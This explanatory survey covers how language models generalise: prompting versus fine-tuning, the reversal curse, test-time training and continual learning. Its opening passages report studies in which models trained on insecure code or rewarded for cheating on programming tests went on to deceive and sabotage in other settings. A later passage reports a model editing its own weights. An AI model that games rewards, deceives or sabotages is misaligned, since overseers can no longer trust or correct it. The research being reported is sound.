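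In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) examine why the model doesn't learn to misbehave only on the training task. They could train a model to give bad advice on just one subject, but they had to add a KL penalty that kept its answers on other subjects close to the original model's. General misalignment achieved a lower loss than the narrow kind for the same size of weight change and was more stable when they perturbed the weights, so gradient descent tends to find it first.

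On-policy training does not prevent such effects. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes a model that learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on programming tests, and then engaged in deception and sabotage in other settings. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced this spread to other settings, much as the security class had in the earlier experiment. Reinforcement learning may keep a model close to its original behaviour while it learns a task, but it still strengthens any behaviour that is rewarded.

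### Facts and dispositions

Facts learned in fine-tuning usually generalize much less than dispositions do. A model fine-tuned on a sentence that names a person and then the company they founded may fail to name the person when asked who founded that company. But a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may give hostile answers on unrelated topics such as politics or family life.

A likely reason is that a fact is useful only in response to certain cues, such as the founder's name, whereas a disposition such as honesty, hostility or politeness can affect almost any answer. Pretraining therefore probably produces representations of dispositions that are shared across many tasks, and a small change to one of them would affect answers on many subjects. A new fact has no comparable representation to adjust, so the model has to build a new link between particular names.

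The findings on personas and on the efficiency of general changes fit this account, but they do not test it directly. A direct test would train the same model on facts and on dispositions, with equal amounts of data and equal changes in the weights, and compare how far each spread. The contrast applies only to what the model learns, since training on facts can still have broad side effects. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained by imitation to answer general knowledge questions, it gained 11 points on those questions and lost an average of 38.5 points on the other tasks tested.

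## The same information in the prompt and in the weights, compared

A developer can give a model new information by putting it in the prompt or by fine-tuning the model on it, and the choice affects which questions the model can then answer. A person who reads the invented sentence "femp are more dangerous than glon" can say what femp are more dangerous than and what is more dangerous than glon. A capable language model with the sentence in its prompt can usually do both. After fine-tuning on the sentence, the same model may be able to answer only the first question.

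### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison uses the same model, data and test, and if possible a similar amount of computation. Many early studies did not meet this standard. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found that several studies favouring fine-tuning compared models of different sizes or used unequal numbers of examples, while some favouring prompting had fine-tuned for only one pass through the data.

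The score also has to mean the same thing for both methods. A fine-tuned model receives the question alone, while a prompted model receives it after a long list of facts, and this can change the loss for reasons unrelated to learning. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, propose a common unit, the number of bits that the new information saves when the model predicts the answers to unseen questions. They prove that, on average,

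bits saved = information stored about the answer + prior repair − decoding loss

Prior repair is the gain from learning what answers look like in general. Decoding loss is what is lost when the model doesn't make full use of the information in the prompt or the weights.

Suppose the question is whether glon are "more" or "less" dangerous than femp, with both answers equally common across the test. The original model assigns each word a probability of 0.2 and the rest to irrelevant words. Learning only that the answer is one of these two words raises both probabilities to 0.5 and saves log₂(0.5/0.2) = 1.32 bits, although the model has learned nothing about femp. Learning the answer from the sentence saves one more bit. A model that has stored the sentence but cannot use it for this question still needs that bit to decode the answer. A test that offers only "more" and "less" avoids counting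 the 1.32 bits as knowledge.

The formula applies to any model, but Chlon and Huang directly compare prompting with fine-tuning in only one language model, GPT-2, released in 2019.

### Invented facts in Gemini

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two methods on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. They used invented facts so that the model could not know the answers from pretraining. They either put the training set in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on it, generally for 200 to 1,000 steps. For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the documents repeated many facts and very long prompts caused interference. They counted the possible answer to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer.

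The sentence about femp comes from a set of 100 comparisons between invented things. Each appeared in ten training examples with different openings, such as "Did you know that". The test was a choice between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". Prompting did modestly better than fine-tuning.

The gap was much larger on descriptions of fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". In the training data, the name always came before the description for one group of celebrities, while both orders appeared in separate examples for a second group. For each test description from the first group, the model had to choose the right name from four options. It was almost always right when the descriptions were in the prompt, but its accuracy was close to zero after fine-tuning.

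The fine-tuned model scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four names. Lampinen and colleagues explain that it always preferred names that had followed a description during training, which were the wrong answers here. The score therefore reflects this preference as well as the model's failure to link the description to the right name.

The gap on femp and glon seems to be smaller partly because of the nonsense words. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, accuracy from the prompt fell substantially.

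Another dataset tested simple logic. In one training example, all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, and the model had to pick the correct conclusion, "All troff are yomp", from six statements about troff and yomp. Fine-tuning produced some correct conclusions, perhaps because word association is enough for the easiest forms of argument, but prompting did much better.

The largest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles, with the real nouns, verbs and adjectives replaced by invented ones. Prompting did moderately better than fine-tuning overall, and its advantage was largest on reversals and logical deductions. Unlike on the celebrity data, fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals. The surrounding facts may have helped, because a model trained on "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can associate eagles with birds without reversing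 the first statement.

Neither method did well on held-out categories. For each of these, the training articles gave only the broader category it belonged to, and the model had to infer everything else. Prompting improved the results very little. Having all the relevant facts in the prompt is evidently not enough when the model must first find them among hundreds of articles.

Lampinen and colleagues also tried an invented procedure, the "derivatoid", which rewrites mathematical expressions, for example by turning 35ˣ into x³⁵ and "sin" into "meep". Prompting did better than fine-tuning with few examples but changed little as the number grew, while fine-tuning improved steadily. The score measured how much the answer overlapped with the correct text, so an incorrect expression could still score high.

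The advantage of prompting also depends on the model. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning beat prompting on some tests, including the deductions in the large dataset.

### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues, who created the celebrity data in 2023, called the failure to answer in the opposite direction the reversal curse. The name can mislead, because reversing a statement can take more than swapping the names in it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test must use a valid inverse relation. The inverse of "femp are more dangerous than glon" is "glon are less dangerous than femp". Swapping only the names produces a false statement, so a model should not learn to make that swap.

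The training loss explains much of the problem. Fine-tuning on the sentence about femp includes the term

−log p(glon | femp are more dangerous than)

This teaches the model to produce "glon" after "femp". The loss has no term for p(femp | glon are less dangerous than), so the update can strengthen this association without creating the reverse one.

When the sentence is in the prompt, both names are available as the model processes the question. If the question mentions glon, an attention layer can match it with "glon" in the sentence. The vector for that earlier token can already contain information about the words before it, including "femp" and "more dangerous". The model can combine this with its knowledge from pretraining that "less" is the opposite of "more", so it can work out the reverse relation when asked, without having stored it.

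The ability to reverse a relation stated in the prompt comes from training, and weaker models may lack it. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) tests small models on sentences such as "The son of Michael is John" and describes an in-context version of the reversal curse in GPT-2.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested the explanation based on the training loss. Ordinary next-token training left the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 near 0% accuracy on reversals, even though the training data showed many other facts in both directions. They then showed the model each sentence with some words hidden and trained it to write the full sentence afterward. From "[hidden] are more dangerous than glon", for example, the model has to recover "femp". Accuracy on reversals rose to 16.7% for the nonsense comparisons and 45.0% for the celebrities.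 When they never hid the first name in each sentence, accuracy fell to 0% on both.

The successful models appeared to store each fact as two separate entries in their weights, one for each direction. Their activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear classifier could not distinguish such a pair from two unrelated facts. However, the classifier could have missed a more complicated connection.

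### Stored facts that a model cannot use

Even in the original direction, a small change in wording can make a stored fact inaccessible. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) first trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on the same set of capitals. One copy saw them only as statements, and the other saw them in five forms, including questions and dialogue. Both copies then learned a different set of invented capitals from statements of the form "The capital of X is Y".

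Both copies completed the original statement correctly more than 99% of the time. When the request was "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen, the first copy scored 0.0% and the second 97.7%. Training the first copy four times as long on the new facts made no difference. Replacing its internal state just before the answer with the state from a successful request raised accuracy to 96.3%, so the facts were not missing.

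The second copy had learned something that depended little on particular facts. Earlier practice with currencies worked nearly as well as practice with capitals, and even practice with wrong capitals helped a good deal. Commercial chat models have seen many kinds of questions in training, so they are less likely to fail because of a colon. But practice with different wordings does not supply a missing reverse link, and the second copy still scored only 16.5% on "X's capital is".

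Combining two stored facts is harder still. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on biomedical and academic facts. One fact might be that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo, and another that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The models recalled 97–100% of the individual facts, but correctly answered only 5–18% of the questions that required them to combine two facts, such as which drug targets a gene expressed in the embryo.

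Dai and colleagues suggest that the model retrieves the first fact in a layer that comes after the layers that would look up the second. To test this, they copied the representation of the question's main subject from one layer to another. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on chained questions rose to between 18% and 54%. These figures are an upper limit, because finding the best layers required the correct answers. Asking the model to reason step by step produced a much smaller gain. A training method based on the same idea nearly doubled Qwen's accuracy on chained questions without harming recall.

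In Chlon and Huang's terms, these are decoding losses, because the weights contain the information but the model cannot use it to answer the question. Dai and colleagues did not test the model with the same facts in the prompt, so their results do not measure how much prompting would have helped.

### Adding inferences to the fine-tuning data

If a model can draw a conclusion from its prompt but not from its weights, it can write the conclusion down before fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues used this to improve the training data in two ways:

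- For each sentence, they asked a language model for rephrasings and reversals. From "femp are more dangerous than glon", it could write "glon are less dangerous than femp".
- For each document, they put the whole training set in the prompt and asked for every consequence of that document. This could connect facts from different articles.

They then fine-tuned Gemini on both the original data and the added inferences. The loss now includes a term for producing "femp" after "glon are less dangerous than", so the weights can also store the second direction.

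Fine-tuning with added inferences did about as well as prompting on the celebrity data, and better on the nonsense comparisons, the simple logic tests and many of the tests on the large dataset. It also helped the smaller Gemini model. Results improved even on rephrased versions of facts already in the training data.

The added inferences were also more effective when documents were split into single sentences, each a separate training example. If "glon are less dangerous than femp" directly follows the original statement, the model can predict "femp" from that statement. The loss is then already low, so training changes the weights little.

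The method works best when the developer can anticipate the kind of inference users will need. The prompt for single sentences included examples of reversals, and reversals were one of the main things the tests measured. A hundred facts have a hundred reversals but 4,950 pairs, most of which yield nothing useful. A prompted model only has to connect the facts that a question requires.

Added text also worked less well for the invented procedure. Fine-tuning on eight examples improved when a program inserted notes before the answer that identified the type of expression. Notes written by a language model or placed after the answer did not help as much. The benefit may therefore have come from the model writing out a useful step before answering, rather than from better storage in the weights.

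### Tests where prompting has no clear advantage

Earlier research had also claimed that prompting generalises better, but on a different kind of task. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023), Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues noted that most of these studies had prompted a very large model, such as GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), and fine-tuned a much smaller one, such as RoBERTa-large (350 million). They repeated the comparison with seven of Meta's open OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and used the same 16 examples for both methods.

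In the main task, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In typical training data, a sentence often follows from one that shares most of its words, so a model can score well by looking for shared words. The out-of-domain test, HANS, contains pairs on which this shortcut fails. For example, a model that relied on it would conclude that "glon are more dangerous than femp" follows from "femp are more dangerous than glon".

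The table shows accuracy on HANS with fine-tuning minus accuracy with prompting, in percentage points. The two columns show which dataset the 16 examples came from.

| Prompted model | Fine-tuned model | RTE | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 125 million | −11 | −7 |
| 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
| 30 billion | 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

The first row reproduces the supposed advantage of prompting by comparing models of very different sizes. When the models are the same size, the advantage largely disappears, and fine-tuning does better in two of the three cases.

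These results do not show that either method was reliable. On two of the three training datasets, most of the prompted models did little better out-of-domain than always giving the most common answer. The performance of fine-tuned models varied with the set of examples and the point in training at which a copy was saved. When Mosbach and colleagues chose copies by their accuracy on ordinary data, as in the table, only the largest models did well on HANS. Choosing by accuracy on the shifted data made smaller models look much better, but developers often don't have such data.

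Ghosh and colleagues used artificial languages so that no model could have seen the task in pretraining. A grammar generates strings of symbols, and the model has to learn the pattern from up to 1,024 of them. Scores measure how reliably the model gives grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with a single error, with 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The study covered 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. It used the best number of training passes for fine-tuning and the best number of example repetitions for prompting.

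Fine-tuning usually worked better than prompting on new strings from the same grammar. After fine-tuning on 512 examples, every model scored above 0.99. Prompting scores varied much more between models. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the average ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral, and newer or larger models were not always better. For three models of about 7 billion parameters, prompting came close to fine-tuning.

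Prompting was also more sensitive to vocabulary. Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar the same but changed the symbols from digits to letters or to tokens that are rare in pretraining data. Prompting worked worst with the rare tokens, while fine-tuning was less affected. Gemini's accuracy similarly fell when nonsense replaced the celebrities' names. Prompting has to rely on the token representations learned in pretraining, whereas fine-tuning can improve them.

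To test out-of-distribution performance, the researchers changed between one and five rules of the grammar. The two methods performed about equally, and both did well only on the language closest to the original. In a natural-language test using MNLI, the researchers found that fine-tuning was better out-of-distribution too.

### Three meanings of generalisation

These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they test different abilities.

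Lampinen and colleagues test whether a model can recombine facts it has been given. The answer about glon follows from the sentence about femp, so the model has all the information it needs. Prompting has an advantage because the model can connect the facts after it has read the question.

HANS tests whether a model avoids the shortcut of counting shared words. The 16 examples may fit both this shortcut and the real rule, and putting them in a prompt does not remove the ambiguity. The outcome depends on which rule the model already tends to use and whether the examples rule out the shortcut. Model size can affect HANS results with both prompting and fine-tuning.

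The grammar test measures how far a learned pattern extends to a different one. If every example has the form "femp are more dangerous than glon", no method could infer from the examples alone that the next language will put the verb first. Equal scores on this test therefore don't rule out a large advantage for prompting on reversals.

The models also differ. Gemini 1.5 Flash could use an entire dataset in its prompt, whereas OPT's context window was 2,048 tokens. Flash-8B's weaker results show that the ranking can change within one family. The 2026 studies use small or older models, including Pythia, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3. They show that the problems with stored facts persist in those models, but they don't measure how large the difference is in the strongest current ones.

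### The cost of each method

Ghosh and colleagues gave fine-tuning and prompting the same data but not the same amount of computation, because the two methods use computation at different times. Fine-tuning uses a lot of it once, during training. Prompting requires the model to process the same information again for every question, unless the software has cached it.

A rough calculation shows when fine-tuning becomes cheaper. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading it in a prompt, because the program must also calculate the gradient. Let D be the number of tokens of information, E the number of passes through them in training, and Q the number of questions. Ignoring the extra cost of attention in long prompts, the two methods cost the same when

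3 × E × D = Q × D, or Q = 3E

Fine-tuning becomes cheaper than putting the information in the prompt after the same number of questions, however much information there is. The break-even point is 30 questions with ten training passes and 150 with 50 passes, as Ghosh and colleagues ran. If the prompt is cached and reusing a cached token costs a tenth as much as processing a new one, the break-even point for ten passes rises to about 290 questions, provided the cache does not expire between questions.

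Generating the added inferences also takes compute. If a model did this for each of the 2,200 articles in the large dataset, with the whole collection in the prompt each time, it would process as much text as in answering 2,200 questions from the prompt. Caching would reduce the compute needed in both cases. Fine-tuning on the longer dataset also takes more compute, and the developer has to test for forgetting. If a fact changes, a developer who uses prompting only has to edit the text, while one who uses fine-tuning needs new training data that correct the fact and every inference drawn from it.

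## Changing the weights while the model is in use

Besides prompting and fine-tuning, a developer can change part of a model's weights while people are using it. Most such methods undo the change after one input or session. Continual learning is more ambitious and aims to keep adding knowledge and skills indefinitely without losing the old ones. Researchers disagree about whether general-purpose AI needs it.

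### The dispute over lasting changes

In an influential essay, *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated their work five out of ten, and, unlike his human editors, they did not improve with practice.

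The models did improve within a session. After Patel had rewritten a few paragraphs of an essay himself, the model's suggestions for the next paragraph became good, but it lost this understanding of his style when the session ended. Written notes were a poor substitute for that understanding. When Claude Code compressed a long session into a summary, it would often reverse an optimisation that he and the model had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. Patel compared the process to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions.

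Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Sutskever argued that humans lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning to make up for it. He imagines a superintelligence as an eager student that learns programming or medicine by trial and error after its release. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his colleague Khurram Javed similarly argue in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations.

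Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying in August 2025 that continual learning might be "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. In February 2026, Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that pretraining, reinforcement learning and in-context learning might be enough without continual learning. He said that a million tokens can hold what a person would need days or weeks to read, and that a model can take in a codebase that a new engineer might need six months to understand. He also saw "a good chance" of solving continual learning within a year or two.

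Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase already serves as an external memory. Much of the disagreement is about how much of a job people can put into text. A video editor's feeling for an audience, for example, is harder to put into text. Amodei expects a sufficiently capable model to work it out from past edits, audience comments and conversations with staff. Patel doubts that anyone can supply that much context, and pointed out that users report worse results with very long prompts. Amodei attributed this to training models on shorter contexts than they are given in use, and considers longer contexts an engineering problem.

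Douglas's prediction has not yet come true. No leading developer appears to have released a general-purpose model whose weights keep updating from ordinary use. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (Lampinen, May 2026) describes a growing sense that continual learning is one of the areas where AI differs most from humans. Amodei's forecast runs until early 2028, and his main claim never depended on it.

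Patel later predicted more gradual progress. In December 2025, he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that in 2026 developers would probably release something they called continual learning. He thought this would be real progress, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. The published research looks more like this piecemeal progress than a single solution.

### Test-time training as an algorithm

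Test-time training has four steps:

1. Choose a self-supervised loss ℓ, which a program can calculate from the input x without knowing the right answer.
2. Take one or more gradient steps on that loss: θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ(θ; x).
3. Use the changed weights θ′ to make the prediction.
4. Either return to θ, or keep θ′ as the starting point for the next input.

The method works only if lowering ℓ also lowers the loss on the real task, L. As with refunds and translation, a small step that lowers ℓ raises L if the gradients of the two losses point in opposite directions. The system can't detect this because it doesn't have the correct answers needed to calculate L.

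### Corrupted images and collapse

In 2020, Yu Sun and colleagues introduced this form of test-time training for image classifiers. They trained a network to name the object in a photograph and also to tell whether a program had rotated the photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Because the program sets the angle, the rotation task needs no human labels.

Suppose a shoe shop uses such a network to sort photographs of returned shoes, and a new warehouse has dim lighting. When a dark photograph arrives, the program rotates copies of it and trains the network to predict the angle of each rotation. Both tasks use the same early layers, so this training can also adapt the features the network uses to recognise shoes. In the experiments, the method improved accuracy on images with added noise, blur or artificial weather. The gains were larger when the network kept its changes from one image to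 the next in a series with the same corruption.

Tent, which Dequan Wang and colleagues published in 2021, doesn't need the second task. It adjusts a small set of scaling and shifting parameters to make the network's predictions more confident. The loss is the entropy of the predictions, H = −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one answer has a probability of 1. On a corrupted version of ImageNet, Tent reduced a standard network's error rate from roughly 60% to 44%.

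Entropy is a risky guide because it rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right. With only two possible answers, let p be the probability of "trainer" and z = ln(p / (1 − p)). If the program can adjust z directly, a gradient step on the entropy changes it by

η z p (1 − p)

This has the same sign as z, so the step always raises the probability of the answer the network already rates as more likely. At p = 0.6, z is 0.405, and a step with η = 1 raises it by 0.097, which brings p to 0.62. If the photograph shows a boot, the update makes the mistake worse. Entropy is lowest for a network that gives "trainer" a probability of 1 every time.

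Over a long stream of images, such errors can compound. Ori Press and colleagues tested this in 2023 on a very long sequence of images whose corruptions changed gradually. All but one of the leading methods, including some designed to prevent collapse, eventually became less accurate than the same network without adaptation. A much simpler method, which restored the original weights every 1,000 steps, matched or outperformed the others on every benchmark in the study.

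Resetting the network, which discards what it has learned, was the safest known way to run these image methods. A likely reason is that a network adapts quickly to a new corruption, so frequent resets lose little and give errors less time to accumulate. But a system that resets itself can't build up knowledge over months, which is the purpose of continual learning.

### Training on the examples in a puzzle

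Language models can use a safer loss when the user supplies examples with correct answers. In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues tried this on ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the model has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

Suppose a puzzle has three example pairs. The program hides one pair and trains the model to predict its answer from the other two, then repeats this with each remaining pair hidden in turn. It also rotates and reflects the grids to create more practice problems. The training updates only a LoRA adapter created for that puzzle. After the model has answered, the program discards the adapter and starts the next puzzle from the original weights.

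With an 8-billion-parameter model, the method solved 53% of the puzzles in ARC's public validation set, a strong result at the time. In some comparisons, accuracy was up to six times that of fine-tuned models without test-time training. Each puzzle follows its own rule, so ARC measures adaptation to unfamiliar tasks, unlike a long-document test. But the researchers had already fine-tuned the models on similar puzzles, so the general format was familiar. The examples also included correct answers, which gave the updates a reliable target that Tent lacks.

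### A memory that learns as it reads

Other researchers build the updates into the network. A fast-weight layer keeps a memory of fixed size, usually a matrix M, and changes it after each token, whereas the attention cache grows with the text.

Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, treat this memory as a small model in training. It receives a key k and tries to predict a value v. One gradient step on the squared error gives the delta rule:

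M_new = M + η (v − Mk) kᵀ

The term in brackets is the memory's error, and kᵀ is the key written as a row. With a step size of η = 1/‖k‖², the updated memory gives exactly the right value for k.

In the shoe shop example, each value contains two numbers, the returns period in weeks and the delivery time in days. The key for trainers is (1, 0) and the key for boots is (0, 1). Walking shoes resemble both, so their key is (1, 1). The memory starts with zeros, and the last two columns show what it outputs for trainers and boots after each update.

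| What the text gives | Key | Value | Error before the update | Trainers afterwards | Boots afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Boots | (0, 1) | (4, 3) | (4, 3) | (2, 1) | (4, 3) |
| New policy for trainers | (1, 0) | (4, 1) | (2, 0) | (4, 1) | (4, 3) |
| Walking shoes | (1, 1) | (4, 2) | (−4, −2) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |

The third update replaces the two-week returns period for trainers with four weeks and leaves the one for boots unchanged. Basic linear attention uses a simpler rule that only adds new values to the memory, so it would now return (6, 2) for trainers, a returns period of six weeks.

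The last update shows how a small memory can forget earlier entries within a single text. Before the update, the memory combines its entries for trainers and boots and predicts (8, 4) for walking shoes. Correcting this prediction makes both earlier entries less accurate because the keys overlap. Real layers have much larger matrices and can keep more keys from overlapping, but their capacity is still limited.

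The step size matters here for the same reason as in the earlier example of gradient descent inside attention. If the key for trainers were (2, 0) and η stayed at 1, the update would multiply the error by 1 − 4 = −3. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues use

η = β / (‖k‖² + λ + ε)

Here β sets how strongly the layer learns, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Before adding new information, the layer multiplies its old contents by 1 − ηλ, so λ makes the memory fade. With ‖k‖² = 1, β = 1, λ = 0.25 and ε practically zero, η is 0.8 and the old contents shrink by a fifth. If β is between 0 and 2, a step does not increase the loss on the current pair, but it can still increase the loss on earlier pairs, as the walking shoes example shows.

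Zhang and colleagues also pair each token's value with the previous token's key, which was the information available when the model had to predict the token. Many fast-weight layers use the token's own key instead. After the model reads the invented brand name "Vellic Marn", the memory links the key for "Vellic" to the value for "Marn". When "Vellic" appears again, it can retrieve "Marn", much as an induction head would.

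Ordinary training, the outer loop, still sets the slow weights that produce the keys, the values and the settings β and λ. The memory resets to zero at the start of each new text.

### From fast weights to larger memories

Several other designs use a memory more complex than a single matrix. In the test-time-training layers that Yu Sun and colleagues proposed in 2024, the memory can be a small neural network that takes gradient steps as it processes input. Google's Titans, from December 2024, places a memory module beside the main model. According to Transformer, the module updates its weights when it encounters surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. *Nested Learning* extended this in 2025 with memories that update at different speeds.

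In end-to-end test-time training, which Arnuv Tandon and colleagues introduced in December 2025, the model trains some of its ordinary feedforward weights to predict the next token of the prompt, and it needs no special memory module. An outer loop prepares the initial weights so that a few training steps on a new text are useful.

A better outer loop can also improve existing designs. Hwang, Wu and colleagues argue in *Reinforced Fast Weights with Next-Sequence Prediction* that predicting one token at a time trains fast-weight models to store the wrong information. Their method, REFINE, finds places where the model is uncertain, has it generate several tokens there, and uses reinforcement learning to reward the whole sequence.

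| Method | What changes during reading | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time-training layers | A small model inside each layer | Language modelling with long contexts |
| Titans | A separate memory module | Language modelling, and finding details in more than 2 million tokens |
| *Nested Learning* | Memories that update at different speeds | Language modelling, long contexts, and learning new material in sequence |
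| End-to-end test-time training | Some feedforward weights | Language modelling with up to 128,000 tokens |
| Zhang and colleagues | A matrix of fixed size | Language modelling, and adding numbers of unfamiliar length |
| Hwang and colleagues | The fast weights of two existing models, with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters | Finding details in long texts, and answering questions about them |

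In normal use, the changes from all these methods disappear when the text ends, except for changes to the slower memories in *Nested Learning*, which are meant to last longer.

Most of the evidence concerns long input, which is a different problem from distribution shift. A model may keep track of a 100,000-token novel because pretraining included many novels, and still fail on a short message of an unfamiliar kind. The addition test is closer to distribution shift because the model has to handle longer sums than it was trained on, although the rule of addition stays the same. Zhang and colleagues report better results on this test, and language-modelling results competitive with other designs. The tests of learning in sequence are more relevant to continual learning, but they used research models much smaller than today's leading products.

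### Adapters generated from text

A network can also learn to produce weight changes. In *Generative Adapter*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained a generator that reads a text and outputs an adapter for a frozen language model. Once trained, the generator needs no gradient steps to produce an adapter. It has about 500 million parameters, and each adapter has 32 million.

It processes text in chunks of 1,024 tokens. For each chunk, the base model calculates a matrix of activations H, with one row per token, and the generator adds a compressed summary to a running total:

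S_new = S + A₂ Hᵀ H B₁

A₂ and B₁ are matrices from the generator's training. S is always a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, however long the text becomes. Two further matrices convert S into the adapter, after a normalisation step that keeps its effects from exploding or vanishing.

The researchers first trained the generator on a billion tokens of web text, using two exercises. In one, the language model had to reproduce the text with the adapter in place but the text removed. In the other, it had to continue the text. They then trained the generator on question answering and other tasks.

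On StreamingQA, a set of questions about news articles, the adapted model scored 31.5 with up to 32,000 tokens of articles. A model fine-tuned only on questions about other articles scored 19.5, but this is a weak comparison because that model had never seen the relevant facts. The generated adapters also did better than a model that was also trained on the test articles, which is a fairer comparison. With short texts, the adapters lost little information compared with putting the whole text in the prompt.

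Chen and colleagues also tested the method on 26 tasks with worked examples, none of which had appeared in the generator's training. Average accuracy was 44.9%, higher than the base model achieved with the examples in its prompt. This is evidence that the method can adapt to new tasks, although the tasks were not chosen to be especially unlike the training data. In a test of how well the model remembered users' conversations, the adapters used a quarter of the computation and memory that prompting with the full history required.

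An adapter lasts as long as someone stores the file, and the base model remains unchanged. A developer could keep one adapter per customer and delete it if something went wrong. Updating an adapter may be harder, because each update only adds to the running total. Unlike the delta rule, this method has no explicit step for removing an old returns policy when a new one arrives.

### Models that write their own training data

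SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues published in June 2025, lets a model write the material for its own fine-tuning. The model reads a passage and writes notes that restate it or list its implications, and a program then trains an adapter on them. In an outer loop, reinforcement learning rewards the model for notes that lead to better answers after training.

SEAL resembles the method of adding inferences to fine-tuning data, except that the model is trained to write useful notes. On questions about passages it could no longer see, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 33.5% after training on the passages alone and 47.0% with SEAL. Notes from the much larger GPT-4.1 gave 46.3%. The questions tested new facts rather than a new kind of task. In another experiment, on puzzles like those in ARC, the model chose its own training settings and practice data. SEAL's changes to the weights can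 persist, but when the model learned one passage after another, its performance on the earlier passages declined.

A stronger model can also write the training material. Inc. Russia describes Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology in which another language model writes artificial news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers. The researchers tested it on 41 invented scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, such as Brazil winning the 2034 football World Cup, which no model could have learned in pretraining. With Synapse, Llama 3.1 reached 73.7% accuracy and Gemma 3 reached 79.1%, compared with 63.3% and 53.7% for one of the best alternative methods.

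The updated models were sometimes less accurate on exact figures, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, and searching an external database worked better for these. Synapse learned from a fixed set of events, so the results do not show whether it would keep working with a continuous supply of real news.

In November 2026, a preprint by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues described a model that edited its own weights with no further training. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), they gave an open 27-billion-parameter model access to its weights, some graded mathematics answers and a programming workspace without training tools. The model could try out an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it.

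Eight sessions under the same rules produced only three submitted edits. The best raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The other two gained 4.0 and 0.5 points, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that damaged them. Each session began with the original weights, so the experiment does not show that improvements can accumulate. The test problems also came from the same subject as the practice problems, and nobody has replicated the result independently.

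### Keeping the changes

A system that keeps its weight changes faces the same forgetting as in ordinary fine-tuning, and developers have less chance to notice it. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton believes catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with continual backpropagation, a method he helped develop, but evidence from large language models supports a more modest claim.

One approach deliberately slows part of the learning. *Fast and Slow Variational Continual Learning* (Paul, Jung and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that keeps an estimate and an uncertainty for each weight. The values after one batch of data become the starting point for the next, and weights with little uncertainty change less. The paper's version combines values from several past batches into this starting point. If a weight's last three estimates were 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, an equal average would start it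 at 0.6 instead of 0.9, reducing the influence of one unusual batch.

The method did better than other ways of restraining weight changes when language models continued pretraining or fine-tuning on new data. It also did better when the task stayed the same but the inputs came from a succession of different sources, which directly tests distribution shift. Because the method slows the drift in the weights, errors the model has learned also take longer to correct.

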